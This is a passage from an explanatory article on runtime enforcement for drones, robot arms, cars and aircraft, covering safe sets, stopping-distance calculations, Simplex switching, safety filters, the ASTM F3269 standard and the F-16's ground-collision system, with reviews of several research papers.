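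The operator could enforce a stricter rule, such as no recording over residential land. Schneider shows that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but blocks behaviour that the original allows. The drone would have no footage of a damaged parcel or a collision in a customer's garden. A better compromise might be to delete images after landing unless something went wrong, and have a reviewer check a sample of those that remain. That protects privacy reasonably well, but it is a different rule from the original.

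### Which rules resist enforcement?

A duty to achieve something eventually, such as delivering a parcel, is a liveness property. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, but a drone can still breach it just because time passes, which its software cannot stop. The software can detect a late delivery, and a reviewer can count the late deliveries and look for the cause.

**Averages over a fleet.** Suppose a city allows no more than 1% of an operator's flights to pass over a school. A monitor on one drone has no record of the other flights, but a central server that approves every flight would have one. Even then, the fleet could exceed 1% in the morning and fall below it by evening, so an early excess may not be a breach. The server could enforce a stricter rule that the running share never exceeds 1%, but the first flight over a school would then have to wait until 99 other flights had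 taken off. A monthly review of the flight records would be simpler and less disruptive.

A runtime enforcer cannot directly check a rule about intent, because it has only the drone's path. A drone that follows a pedestrian to harass them may take the same path as one delivering a parcel further down the street. The enforcer could forbid the drone to stay near one person for more than two minutes, but this would stop some innocent flights and miss short harassing ones. A reviewer can read the operator's instructions and ask the staff what the flight was for.

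Rules that use words such as "reasonable" are hard to reduce to a fixed number. An engineer could translate "keep a reasonable distance from bystanders" as 10 metres, but that might be farther than necessary from a customer waiting for a parcel and much too close to a frightened horse. To judge whether the drone acted reasonably, somebody also has to consider what else it could have done, and Schneider's monitor doesn't have that information.

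*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a system for enforcing vague instructions such as "be empathetic". A second AI model checks the first model's proposed responses and can block or redirect them. The researchers used the system for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. They say it gives no absolute guarantee, because it can misjudge the situation and social norms are hard to turn into criteria. Using a language model to interpret a vague rule may make enforcement more flexible, but its judgement of whether a response follows the rule is still an estimate.

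### Can a safe command still ruin the mission?

An enforcer can refuse commands that would make a machine's task impossible to finish, though it can't make the machine finish the task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested this idea in simulation. Each mission required a car to pass certain checkpoints and reach a destination without entering restricted areas or running out of fuel. A car could fail its mission without endangering anybody, for example by driving past the turning for a checkpoint.

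Tsai and Hariri's monitor predicts the effects of each command to the car several steps ahead. It rejects the command if any predicted step brings the car too close to a collision or the road edge, or leaves it unable to complete the mission. The car then slows down and follows its lane. They inserted faulty commands that made the car skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or waste fuel, and ran 108 simulations for each method.

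| Method | Missions completed | Rate of detecting that the mission had become infeasible | Average interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Looks ahead, driving safety only | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Checks mission rules in the current state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Looks ahead, driving safety and mission rules | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

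The margin of error on the completion rates is 8 or 9 percentage points, so the improvement to 73% is probably not chance. The monitor that checked only the current state detected many of the problems and intervened far more often than the new one, but the car completed no more missions than it did without enforcement. That monitor often acted too late. When the new monitor looked ahead only one step, the car completed 52% of its missions, compared with 72% for four steps and 73% for eight.

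The result also held in a smaller test with a learned controller, in which the mission-level monitor raised completion from 28% to 75% over 36 runs. The rate of nuisance activations is less certain. In a test without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands. The rate varied with how far ahead the monitor looked, but showed no steady pattern. The completion rates in the fault-free test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that it included very few runs.

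These results come from one simulator, with faults that Tsai and Hariri chose to suit the question. They examined 30 runs in which their own method failed. Detection was late or absent in nine, but the fallback action had started in all 30 and wasn't enough to save the mission. The fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane, so it can't return the car to a checkpoint it has already passed.

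## How early must enforcement act?

A fallback action isn't always enough, as in Tsai and Hariri's failed missions. Braking, for example, can't prevent a collision or keep a drone inside a boundary if it starts too late. For many safety constraints, engineers can calculate the last moment at which the fallback action still works. That moment depends on the machine's speed, brakes and software delays.

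### Why isn't it enough to check that no rule is broken yet?

The safe set is smaller than what Hobbs and colleagues call the "constraint set", which is all the states in which the machine currently obeys its constraints. They calculate the difference for a simple model of a car driving straight at a wall. The wall is at position 0 and the car's position, x1, is negative, so the distance to the wall is −x1. The car's speed towards the wall is x2, and its acceleration can be anything between −1 and 1, in arbitrary units.

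The car is in the constraint set as long as it hasn't passed the wall. To find the safe set, suppose the car brakes as hard as it can. With a deceleration of 1, it needs a distance of x2²/2 to stop. That must be no greater than −x1, so an approaching car is safe when:

−2·x1 − x2² ≥ 0

The highest safe speed is therefore √(−2·x1), which is 4 when the car is 8 units from the wall and 2 when it is 2 units away. A car 2 units away with a speed of 3 needs 4.5 units to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever the driver does. A monitor that checked only position would report no problem until the crash. If the car is standing still or reversing, every position short of the wall is safe.

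The safe set also depends on the fallback action. If the backup controller brakes at only half strength, the highest safe speed at 8 units falls from 4 to about 2.8. An operator who wants gentler braking therefore has to accept earlier intervention.

### How far from the boundary must the drone brake?

Suppose the delivery drone is flying straight towards the edge of its permitted area at 15 metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and 0.3 seconds pass between the moment it reaches the trigger point and the moment it brakes at full strength. If v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration, the drone needs:

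v·t + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.3 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 4.5 + 22.5 = 27 metres

If the drone's position estimate may be wrong by 3 metres, the enforcement layer has to act 30 metres from the edge. The 0.3 seconds might break down as follows.

| Source of delay | What takes the time | Delay | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Waiting for the next reading and turning it into a position | 0.10 s | 1.5 m |
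| Computing | Checking the command and choosing a fallback action | 0.05 s | 0.75 m |
| Communication | Carrying the new command to the motors | 0.05 s | 0.75 m |
| Actuation | Changing the motors' speed and tilting the drone back | 0.10 s | 1.5 m |

Delays on a real machine vary, so the margin has to cover the longest plausible total rather than the average. Part of the delay depends on how often the sensors send readings. The small test car in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) had a laser scanner that sent 40 readings a second and a camera that sent 20. The newest reading could therefore be up to 25 milliseconds old for the scanner, or 50 for the camera, before another arrived.

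If the check takes an extra 0.5 seconds, perhaps because the drone has to wait for an answer from a distant server, the drone flies another 7.5 metres, so the enforcement layer has to act 37.5 metres from the edge. If the operator leaves the trigger at 30 metres, then in the worst case the drone crosses the boundary at nearly 9 metres per second and stops 7.5 metres beyond it. The operator could also keep the 30-metre trigger and limit the drone to about 12.9 metres per second.

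Speed matters more than delay for a fast machine, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 30 metres per second, with the original 0.3-second delay, the drone would need 99 metres to stop instead of 27.

The calculation also assumes that the drone holds its speed during the delay, but a faulty primary controller might accelerate it towards the boundary. If the drone accelerated at 5 metres per second squared for the full 0.3 seconds, it would need about 32 metres to stop, plus the 3 metres for position error. A careful engineer would base the calculation on the worst command the primary controller could send.

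### How far from the worker must the arm stop?

The wall in the car example doesn't move, but a worker might be walking towards the arm while it brakes. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a space with people, accounts for this in its formula for the protective separation distance. If the worker and the arm each move at a constant speed until the arm starts to brake, and the worker keeps walking until it stops, the formula is:

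S = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the worker's speed, v_r is the arm's speed, T_r is the system's reaction time and T_s is the arm's stopping time. B is the distance the arm travels while braking. C allows for how far part of the body can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the worker and the arm.

Suppose the worker walks at 1.6 metres per second and the arm moves towards them at 1.0 metres per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The intrusion allowance is 0.2 metres and the position uncertainty is 0.1 metres.

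| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Worker walks until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Arm moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Arm moves while braking | Measured | 0.15 |
| Intrusion allowance | Given | 0.20 |
| Position uncertainty | Given | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.19 |

The arm must therefore start its stop while the worker is still about 1.19 metres away. More than half of that distance comes from the worker's movement, which the arm can't affect. Slowing the arm helps mainly because it then stops sooner. At 0.5 metres per second with the same braking force, the arm would stop in 0.15 seconds after travelling about 0.04 metres, and the required distance would fall to 0.79 metres.

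An extra 0.5 seconds of reaction time would raise the original total to 2.49 metres, because both the worker and the arm keep moving. For a worker travelling at 3 metres per second on one of the electric carts missed in the warehouse's risk assessment, the distance is 1.75 metres. An arm set for walking speed would therefore begin to stop more than half a metre too late.

ISO/TS 15066 dates from 2016. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 now covers speed and separation monitoring, so a company installing a robot arm should take the formula's exact terms and default values from that edition.

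### Should engineers calculate the safe set in advance?

A short formula is enough for the car, the drone and the arm because each moves in a straight line. A real drone also turns, climbs, carries different loads and flies in wind. Engineers can either work out its safe set before the flight or have the drone check during the flight whether it could still recover. Hobbs and colleagues call these the explicit and implicit approaches.

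In the explicit approach, engineers calculate the boundary of the safe set on a large computer and store it on the machine, which then only has to check which side of the boundary it is on. The check is fast, but the calculation can become impossible for a complicated machine. If engineers divide each variable into 100 values, a model with two variables, such as position and speed, has 10,000 combinations, and a model with six has a trillion. Shortcuts often produce a safe set much smaller than the true one, so enforcement intervenes when it doesn't need to.

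In the implicit approach, the machine simulates its fallback action. Before accepting a command, a drone could predict where the command would take it and then simulate braking from there. It accepts the command if the simulated drone stays inside the permitted area throughout and ends in a state that engineers already know is safe, such as hovering. The simulation has to end in such a state because it can cover only a few seconds, while the safe set requires that the machine can keep to its constraints indefinitely. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its simulation might end in a circle it can keep flying, and a spacecraft's might end in a safe orbit.

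This approach is easier to update when conditions change. If the drone picks up a heavier parcel, the software can change the weight in its simulation, whereas a stored safe set might have to be completely recalculated. But the machine has to run the simulation in time, and small errors in the starting position or wind estimate can grow as the prediction gets longer. The simulation also checks only a finite number of moments, so it could miss a brief boundary crossing between them. Engineers can use shorter time steps or add a margin to prevent this.

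### How well does prediction on the machine work?

A single simulated path can be wrong if the machine's speed or position differs slightly from the estimate. Reachability analysis avoids this by calculating every state the machine could reach, given limits on those errors. It used to be too slow to run on a moving machine. Musau and colleagues tested a faster version on a one-tenth-scale racing car and in simulation.

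Twenty times a second, their software calculates where the car could be over the next second if it held the primary controller's current command. It covers these positions with a chain of boxes, each deliberately slightly too large. If a box touches a wall, an obstacle or the predicted positions of another car, a safety controller takes over. The researchers chose one second partly because the car could stop within that time at the speeds they tested.

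The calculation has 25 milliseconds to run. It starts with long time steps and, if time remains, repeats with steps half as long, which makes the boxes fit more tightly and reduces nuisance activations. On the car's own computer, it took about 10 milliseconds on average and missed no more than 0.03% of its deadlines. But at 1 metre per second, the slowest calculation in each one-minute run took 32 milliseconds on average, so planning around the average time would underestimate the longest delays.

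In simulation, Musau and colleagues tried three primary controllers at three speeds, with different numbers of cars and with or without obstacles. They ran each of the 12 combinations five times per controller. The collision rates they report correspond to these totals:

| Primary controller | Runs with a collision, no enforcement | Runs with a collision, with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
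| Neural network that steers from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Steers towards the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Enforcement helped the two controllers that crashed most, but it didn't make the neural network safe. One reason is that nobody had verified the safety controller, a slower version of the gap-steering controller. Even if enforcement correctly predicted a crash and switched to this backup, the car might still crash.

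The gap-steering controller did worse with enforcement, although the researchers write that its collisions decreased. All ten of its collisions with enforcement happened at the lowest speed with the smaller number of cars, where it had none without enforcement. The safety controller drove at no more than 0.3 metres per second and the other cars drove at 0.5, so they may have hit it from behind.

In later tests, Musau and colleagues eliminated all collisions by looking further ahead, but the safety controller then took over much more often. When they allowed for errors of up to 30% in the numbers describing how the car accelerates, the boxes covered about eight times the area, and the neural network's share of the driving fell from 80% to 45%.

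### What does a guarantee of safety assume?

Musau and colleagues assumed that the other cars would keep their speed and direction for the next second. If one swerved, the boxes could be in the wrong place. SANDO, a drone planner from MIT, avoids this problem by assuming only that obstacles stay below a known top speed, whichever way they move.

The proof in *SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) is more limited than *MIT’s drone brain neutralizes hazards in disaster zones* (Kardoudi, 2026) suggests when it describes the system as "guaranteeing collision avoidance without prior mapping". SANDO plans the drone's path itself instead of checking another controller's commands, but it also has to predict which places will still be safe when the drone gets there.

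It divides the planned flight into short pieces, usually five. For each piece, it enlarges every moving obstacle by the distance the obstacle could travel before that piece ends, which is its top speed multiplied by the time. It then adds an allowance for position errors and the drone's size, and plans a path through the remaining space. It treats places its sensors haven't seen as occupied, and assumes an obstacle could emerge from them at top speed.

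In flights with a real drone, Kondo and colleagues set the obstacles' assumed top speed at 0.6 metres per second and the allowance at 0.3 metres. To predict where an obstacle might be one second later, SANDO therefore enlarged it by 0.9 metres in every direction, before adding the drone's size. A person running at 3 metres per second could be 3 metres away by then, far outside the enlarged region, and the drone could hit them even though its software had calculated the region correctly.

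Assuming a very high top speed for the obstacles wouldn't solve the problem, because the enlarged obstacles would eventually leave no room to fly. The researchers saw a similar effect in a simulation with 200 obstacles. When they enlarged each obstacle by the distance it could cover during the whole plan, instead of during each piece of it, the share of successful flights fell from 100% to 30%.

The guarantee also requires that SANDO doesn't underestimate the obstacles' size or misjudge their positions by more than the allowance, and that the drone follows its planned path exactly. In simulations where SANDO received the obstacles' true positions, it succeeded in all 30 runs. When it had to find them with a simulated camera, its best success rates were 80%, 60% and 40% in increasingly crowded scenes. Most of the collisions happened because it detected an obstacle too late.

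The real drone completed 12 flights among moving obstacles without a collision, and SANDO typically took about 20 milliseconds to plan a new path. Even so, Kondo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee "does not strictly hold on hardware". In the four flights where they could measure it, the average error in an obstacle's estimated position ranged from 0.29 to 0.43 metres, which would nearly use up or exceed the 0.3-metre allowance. The drone also strayed from its planned path.

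In one flight, SANDO first tracked an obstacle only 1.2 seconds before the drone's closest approach to it. Over the next 2.5 seconds, 78% of SANDO's attempts to find a new path failed. After each failure, the drone continued on its previous path, which SANDO had planned using only the obstacles known at the time.

Even if every assumption holds, the proof covers only the current plan, which ends with the drone hovering. If SANDO hasn't found a new path by then, an obstacle could hit the hovering drone. Hovering is a safe final state beside a fixed boundary, but not necessarily among moving obstacles. Kondo and colleagues discuss having the drone fly away instead, but that works only if the drone is faster than every obstacle and has open space around it.

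## How does an enforcement layer override or correct a command?

When a command would take a machine out of its safe set, the enforcement layer can either switch to a backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture, or correct the command with a safety filter.

### How does the Simplex architecture work?

Suppose the delivery drone's primary controller is a neural network that finds fast routes between buildings, while its backup controller can only brake and hover. Many times a second, the enforcement layer goes through these steps:

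1. The primary controller proposes a command, such as "accelerate north".
2. The monitor calculates where the drone would be, and how fast it would be moving, if it obeyed.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the switch passes the command to the motors.
4. If it isn't, the switch sends the backup controller's command instead, and the drone brakes.
5. When the drone meets a release condition, the switch gives control back to the neural network.

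Hobbs and colleagues explain why this works whatever the primary controller does. The drone starts in its safe set, and the backup controller can always keep it there. The neural network's commands take effect only if they leave the drone in that set, so the backup controller can always take over and keep the drone safe. This is true for any neural network, even one that is badly trained or malicious.

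*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the name to a 1998 paper by Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan about upgrading control systems safely while they run. An engineer could try a new controller on a working plant because the old one was ready to take over. Sha applied the idea to aerospace in 2001 and described it as using "simplicity to control complexity".

### What does the aviation standard ask for?

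The standards body ASTM International standardized this architecture for aircraft in F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard was written with drones in mind, but it may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems. It calls runtime enforcement "run-time assurance" (RTA) and gives the parts the following names.

| ASTM's name | Job | On the delivery drone |
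|---|---|---|
| Complex Function | Does the task, but lacks the evidence that aviation authorities normally want | The neural network that chooses the route |
| Input Manager | Checks incoming data before the other safety parts use it | Compares the satellite position with the drone's speed and heading |
| Safety Monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and selects who should have control | Checks whether the drone could still stop inside the permitted area |
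| RTA Switch | Passes on the selected output | Sends one set of commands to the motors |
| Recovery Function | Produces commands meant to keep the aircraft safe | Brakes and hovers |

A person can fill the role of the Complex Function or the Recovery Function. In one of the standard's examples, an autopilot keeps learning in flight. If it tries something unsafe, a recovery function takes over, and the pilot can still disengage the autopilot and fly by hand.

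ASTM's *Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021, with changes from the 2017 first edition marked) distinguishes a bound from a trigger threshold. In the earlier drone calculation, the edge of the permitted area is the bound and the line 30 metres inside it is the threshold. Under the standard, the enforcement system has failed if the drone crosses the bound, even if the neural network was steering it out of the permitted area.

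The safety parts have to be as trustworthy as the neural network would have needed to be without them. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, explain that if a function needs the strictest level of design assurance, so do the parts that keep it within bounds. Enforcement therefore keeps the same standard of proof but applies it to parts small enough for engineers to verify. For the drone, they would have to verify the safe set, the backup controller, the monitor's timing and the data it uses, as well as the switch.

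The operator also has to establish that, in all the conditions the drone is meant to fly in, a monitor can detect the misbehaviour and a backup controller can deal with it. If the backup controller can't keep the drone hovering reliably in winds above 12 metres per second, the operator has to add another that can or keep the drone on the ground in stronger winds.

In return, the manufacturer has a lot of freedom to choose and change the primary controller. It can use a part from the car industry, or one whose source code is unavailable, and it can upgrade the neural network after certification with few changes to the approval. But the manufacturer can rely on the monitor only for the constraints that the monitor checks. If the monitor checks only the drone's position, it won't catch an upgrade that makes the drone film people's gardens.

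### When should the primary controller get control back?

An unlatched switch returns control as soon as the monitor's danger condition clears. This interrupts the task as little as possible, but it can cause chattering, in which control passes rapidly back and forth. If the neural network keeps commanding the drone to leave the permitted area, the drone might brake, accelerate again a moment later, and then brake again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chattering can wear out actuators, interrupt other components and make the ride unpleasant.

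A latched switch keeps the backup controller in charge until a separate release condition is met. For example, the backup controller might take over when the drone is 30 metres from the edge, and the neural network might regain control only when the drone is 60 metres away. The backup controller must be able to meet that condition by flying the drone back inside, because if it could only hover, the drone would stay near the edge until its battery ran low.

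Some systems wait for a person to assess the problem or reset the computer before returning control, and others never return it. The German Aerospace Center studied a cargo drone called ALAADy that would fly low over unpopulated land. If the drone crosses its virtual fence, the enforcement system ends the flight so that it can't fly over a town.

The 2017 edition of the standard also treated repeated interventions on one mission as a possible sign that the primary controller was malfunctioning. A reviewer can look for this pattern in the intervention log. If a drone brakes at its boundary 50 times in one flight, its route planner probably has a fault, even though the drone hasn't broken the rule.

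### Can the backup controller go unproven too?

Engineers can often prove that a controller brakes properly, but proving that one can steer 15 aircraft across each other's paths is much harder. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks made while the machine is running.

In this design, the backup controller proposes a whole plan instead of a single command. The plan starts with the primary controller's command and ends by bringing the machine to safety, for example "accelerate north for one step, brake for three seconds, then hover". A verified decision module, which combines the monitor and the switch, checks the plan by simulation, or by reachability analysis if the machine faces disturbances such as wind.

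If the plan is safe throughout, and the machine can safely repeat the plan's last command forever, the module stores the plan and carries out its first step. The two controllers then produce another plan for the next step. If the new plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the stored plan. The primary controller regains influence as soon as a new plan passes.

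Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers produce, provided it starts with a safe plan and the module accepts only safe ones. A module that rejected every new plan would also keep the machine safe, but it wouldn't be useful. They therefore also prove that the primary controller keeps full control when its commands always leave a way to recover, the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. A poor backup controller can thus make the machine less useful without making it less safe.

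In one simulation, neural networks controlled 15 F-16 aircraft that started around a circle and flew across it. Two aircraft collided without the extra checks, but with them all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart and settled into a pattern like a roundabout.

This safety guarantee, like others, holds only if the model is accurate. As with SANDO's fallback paths, a stored plan protects a drone only from dangers that the decision module accounted for when it checked the plan.

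The checks can also require a lot of computation for a small onboard computer. If they often don't finish in time, the machine keeps following its stored plans, and the primary controller has little effect. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unverified controllers on separate hardware so that a crash in one of them doesn't stop the decision module.

### What did NASA prove about switching?

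The safety argument for Simplex is short, but it leaves out what the machine does between checks. In 2024 Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, included those gaps in a formal proof. They work mostly at NASA's Langley Research Center and used a theorem prover, which is software that checks every step of a mathematical argument. They treated the primary controller as a black box and proved a general rule. A system with a switch is safe if engineers can show four things:

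- The machine starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition for primary control holds or the backup controller can take over safely.
- While the primary controller is in charge, the machine stays safe between checks. If the monitor's condition fails, the machine is still in a state that the backup controller can handle.
- From any such state, the backup controller keeps the machine safe for as long as it runs.
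- When the backup controller's own monitor triggers the return of control, the monitor's condition for primary control holds again.

One of their examples, which resembles the delivery drone's problem, is a fixed-wing aircraft that has to stay inside a circular airspace. Unproven software can fly it anywhere within an inner circle, and a backup controller takes over in the ring between that circle and the boundary. The controller turns the aircraft anticlockwise until it faces the centre, then flies it straight there.

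The ring must be as wide as the distance the aircraft can fly between two checks, plus the diameter of its turn. Suppose the aircraft flies at up to 20 metres per second and turns at 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) per second, and a monitor checks its position twice a second. It can fly 10 metres between checks and needs 80 metres to turn, so the ring must be 90 metres wide. Checking ten times a second would narrow the ring by only 8 metres, because the aircraft would still need 80 metres to turn.

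In another example, one drone follows another. While proving that the follower keeps its distance, Slagel and colleagues found that the time between checks can't be longer than the follower takes to brake from its top speed to its lowest. A team that relied on test flights could easily miss a requirement like this if its monitor happened to check often enough to meet it.

The airspace example leaves out height and wind, so an operator who copied the 90-metre ring might find it too narrow on a windy day. Slagel and colleagues also say they don't address the many difficulties of using such systems in industry.

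### How does a safety filter correct a command?

A Simplex switch selects either the primary controller's command or the backup controller's. A safety filter selects the safe command closest to the primary controller's from all the commands the machine can carry out.

In the earlier model of a car approaching a wall, the car was safe as long as −2·x1 − x2² was at least zero, where −x1 is the distance to the wall and x2 is the speed. Call this expression h. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. If the car's acceleration is u, then x1 changes at the rate x2 and x2 changes at the rate u, so:

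rate of change of h = −2·x2·(1 + u)

The filter limits how fast h can fall, and the limit gets stricter as h gets smaller:

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

Engineers choose the positive number α. When h reaches zero, it can't fall further, so the car can't leave the safe set. If there is always an available command that satisfies this condition, engineers call h a control barrier function.

Suppose the car is 5 units from the wall and approaching it at a speed of 2, so x1 = −5, x2 = 2 and h = 10 − 4 = 6. The primary controller commands an acceleration of +0.5. If α is 0.5, h can fall by no more than 0.5 × 6 = 3 per unit of time:

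−2 × 2 × (1 + u) ≥ −3, so u ≤ −0.25

The permitted command closest to +0.5 is −0.25, so the filter makes the car brake gently. If α is 2, h can fall by up to 12 per unit of time, which would allow an acceleration of up to 2. That is more than the car's maximum of 1, so the filter passes the command of +0.5 unchanged.

A Simplex switch would also let the command through and intervene only when the car reached the edge of its safe set. If the primary controller keeps commanding +0.5, the three designs behave as follows.

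| Design | First intervention | Hardest braking (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, α = 0.5 | Immediately | About 0.5 |
| Filter, α = 2 | After about 0.4 units of time | Almost 1 |
| Switch | After about 0.9 units of time | 1 |

When the switch acts, the car is 3 units from the wall and moving at about 2.4. It then brakes as hard as it can and stops exactly at the wall, though a real design would add a margin. The stricter filter gives a gentler ride but slows the car down. When the switched car stops, after about 3.3 units of time, the car with the stricter filter is still about 0.7 units from the wall.

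The filter has a bigger advantage when the machine can move in several directions. If the drone flies diagonally towards the edge of its permitted area, the filter can remove the part of the command that points outwards and let the drone continue along the edge. A backup controller that only brakes and hovers would stop it altogether.

Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory that depends on a safety filter. People anywhere can submit code over the internet to control a group of small wheeled robots in its 12-by-14-foot arena. The staff can't check every program for mistakes, so the filter changes users' commands only as much as needed to prevent collisions. This is easier because the robots are simple enough for engineers to calculate the safe set in advance.

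### Is it better to switch or to filter?

Neither method is better for every machine.

| | Switch to a backup controller | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Abrupt | Usually gradual |
| Computing load | Low with a stored safe set, higher if the machine simulates its fallback action | Has to solve an optimisation problem as well |
| What engineers must prove | The backup controller keeps the machine in its safe set | Some available command always satisfies the filter's condition |
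| Rapid switching back and forth | Likely near the edge unless the switch is latched | Absent in theory, possible with noisy sensors |
| Lost performance | None until the switch acts, then the primary controller loses all control | Smaller corrections that start earlier |

Researchers disagree about whether filters prevent rapid switching, known as chattering. Hobbs and colleagues write that filters eliminate it, because small changes in the machine's state produce only small changes in the command. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists chattering as one of the main drawbacks of filters, on the grounds that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the filter's constraint on and off repeatedly.

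The car model suggests how both could be right. Rearranging the filter's condition gives u ≤ −1 + α·h/(2·x2). If α is 0.5 and the sensors cause an error of 0.1 in h, the highest permitted acceleration shifts by about 0.01 when the car's speed is 2. At a speed of 0.1, the same error shifts it by 0.25, a quarter of the car's full braking power. So the filter could be smooth in a noise-free simulation and still make a real car jerk as it slowly approaches the wall.

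Filters can also be harder to build. For many machines, the filter's calculation is a standard problem that computers solve quickly. But Jäger and colleagues point out that it's difficult to guarantee an answer in time if a machine's movement depends on its commands in a more complicated way. Finding a valid control barrier function for a complicated machine with limited power is still an open problem.

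There may be no command that satisfies all of a filter's constraints, for example if another aircraft forces the drone towards the edge of its permitted area. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for such cases, so a practical filter may also need a switch.

Engineers could instead blend the two controllers' commands, giving the backup controller more weight as the danger grows. This makes the handover smooth, but the average of two safe commands isn't always safe. If the primary controller steers left around a tree and the backup controller steers right, the blended command could send the drone straight into it. Jäger and colleagues consider blended systems hard to certify, partly because the two controllers can cancel each other out.

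A switch is probably enough for a warehouse arm that only has to stop when somebody comes close, and it's easier to verify than a filter. A filter makes more sense for a machine that spends much of its time near a limit, such as a drone that inspects buildings along the edge of its permitted area.

### How should a machine choose among several backup controllers?

A single backup controller can be needlessly restrictive. If a drone can only brake, the monitor has to act while there is still room to brake, even if the drone could have turned away later. With several fallback actions, the monitor can wait until only one would still work and then use it. Hobbs and colleagues report that one aircraft collision-avoidance system considers nine manoeuvres.

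Jäger and colleagues applied this idea to a wheeled robot that has to stay close to a planned path, as a parcel robot might on a pavement. Before the robot sets off, software calculates the position and heading errors from which each backup controller is certain to bring it back to the path. It does this separately for different conditions, because a controller that recovers well on a straight path might not do so on a sharp bend. The robot then only has to combine the stored results that match its current situation. It can switch from the primary controller to a backup, or from one backup to another if that would help it recover faster.

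Switching too quickly between backup controllers can make a machine unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own. A common remedy is to keep each controller active for a minimum time before switching again.

The researchers tested the system in two kinds of simulation and on a real robot, whose primary controller had learned by imitating examples. They report that the system kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which was still less than 10% of the control cycle. In these tests, "safe" meant close enough to the planned path, so the results provide little evidence about whether the system can avoid pedestrians.

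Correcting a command is harder when the backup controllers protect different constraints. Suppose a drone is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same time. Engineers could build a separate monitor for each constraint and have the system respond to the most urgent danger first. Each part is then easier to verify, but the drone might climb away from the ground and straight over the boundary. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both constraints. Hobbs and colleagues say this performs better but takes much more time and money to develop.

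### What does the F-16's ground-collision system show?

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rescued an unconscious student pilot over Arizona in 2016, is a Simplex design with a human as the primary controller. ASTM's standard uses ground-collision avoidance as its first example.

Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started to recover now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path touches the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the aircraft is certain to clear the ground, and the pilot can interrupt it at any time.

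The F-16 version always uses this one manoeuvre, even when another might work better. Engineers could verify it in advance, and it needs little computing power. Pilots recognise it from their training, which made them more willing to trust it.

To decide how long the system should wait before acting, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to recover. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so a later intervention shouldn't be a nuisance.

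The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Auto GCAS therefore doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a system it depends on has failed. If the navigation system gave the wrong orientation, for instance, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues say this order of priorities was critical to the system's acceptance.

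The 2016 rescue shows that enforcement can work on a fast aircraft in ordinary service. It also shows that engineers can protect an aircraft without predicting everything its primary controller might do, since the controller here was a pilot, and nobody can write a complete mathematical model of a pilot.

However, Auto GCAS's problem is unusually easy in some ways. The ground doesn't move, the aircraft carries a map of it, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. A delivery drone that climbs to avoid a roof might hit a power line or another drone. The warehouse arm can't rely on a stored map to predict where a worker will be.

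Gaps in Auto GCAS's protection are also acceptable because a trained pilot flies the aircraft when the system is inactive. If an autonomous drone's enforcement layer switched off for every landing, an unproven neural network would fly it alone, close to the ground and to people. Under the ASTM approach, the manufacturer would have to develop another monitor and backup controller for landings, or not allow them.

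Skilled pilots also rarely need the F-16's system to rescue them. Hobbs and colleagues give its reliability as 98%. If that means it would prevent 98 of every 100 crashes, it greatly benefits pilots who may never need it. But suppose a drone's neural network commands it to leave the permitted area 1,000 times a year. An enforcement layer with the same success rate would fail to stop the drone about 20 times, so the manufacturer would need either a far more reliable layer or a better neural network.

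## Can enforcement work on robots driven by foundation models?

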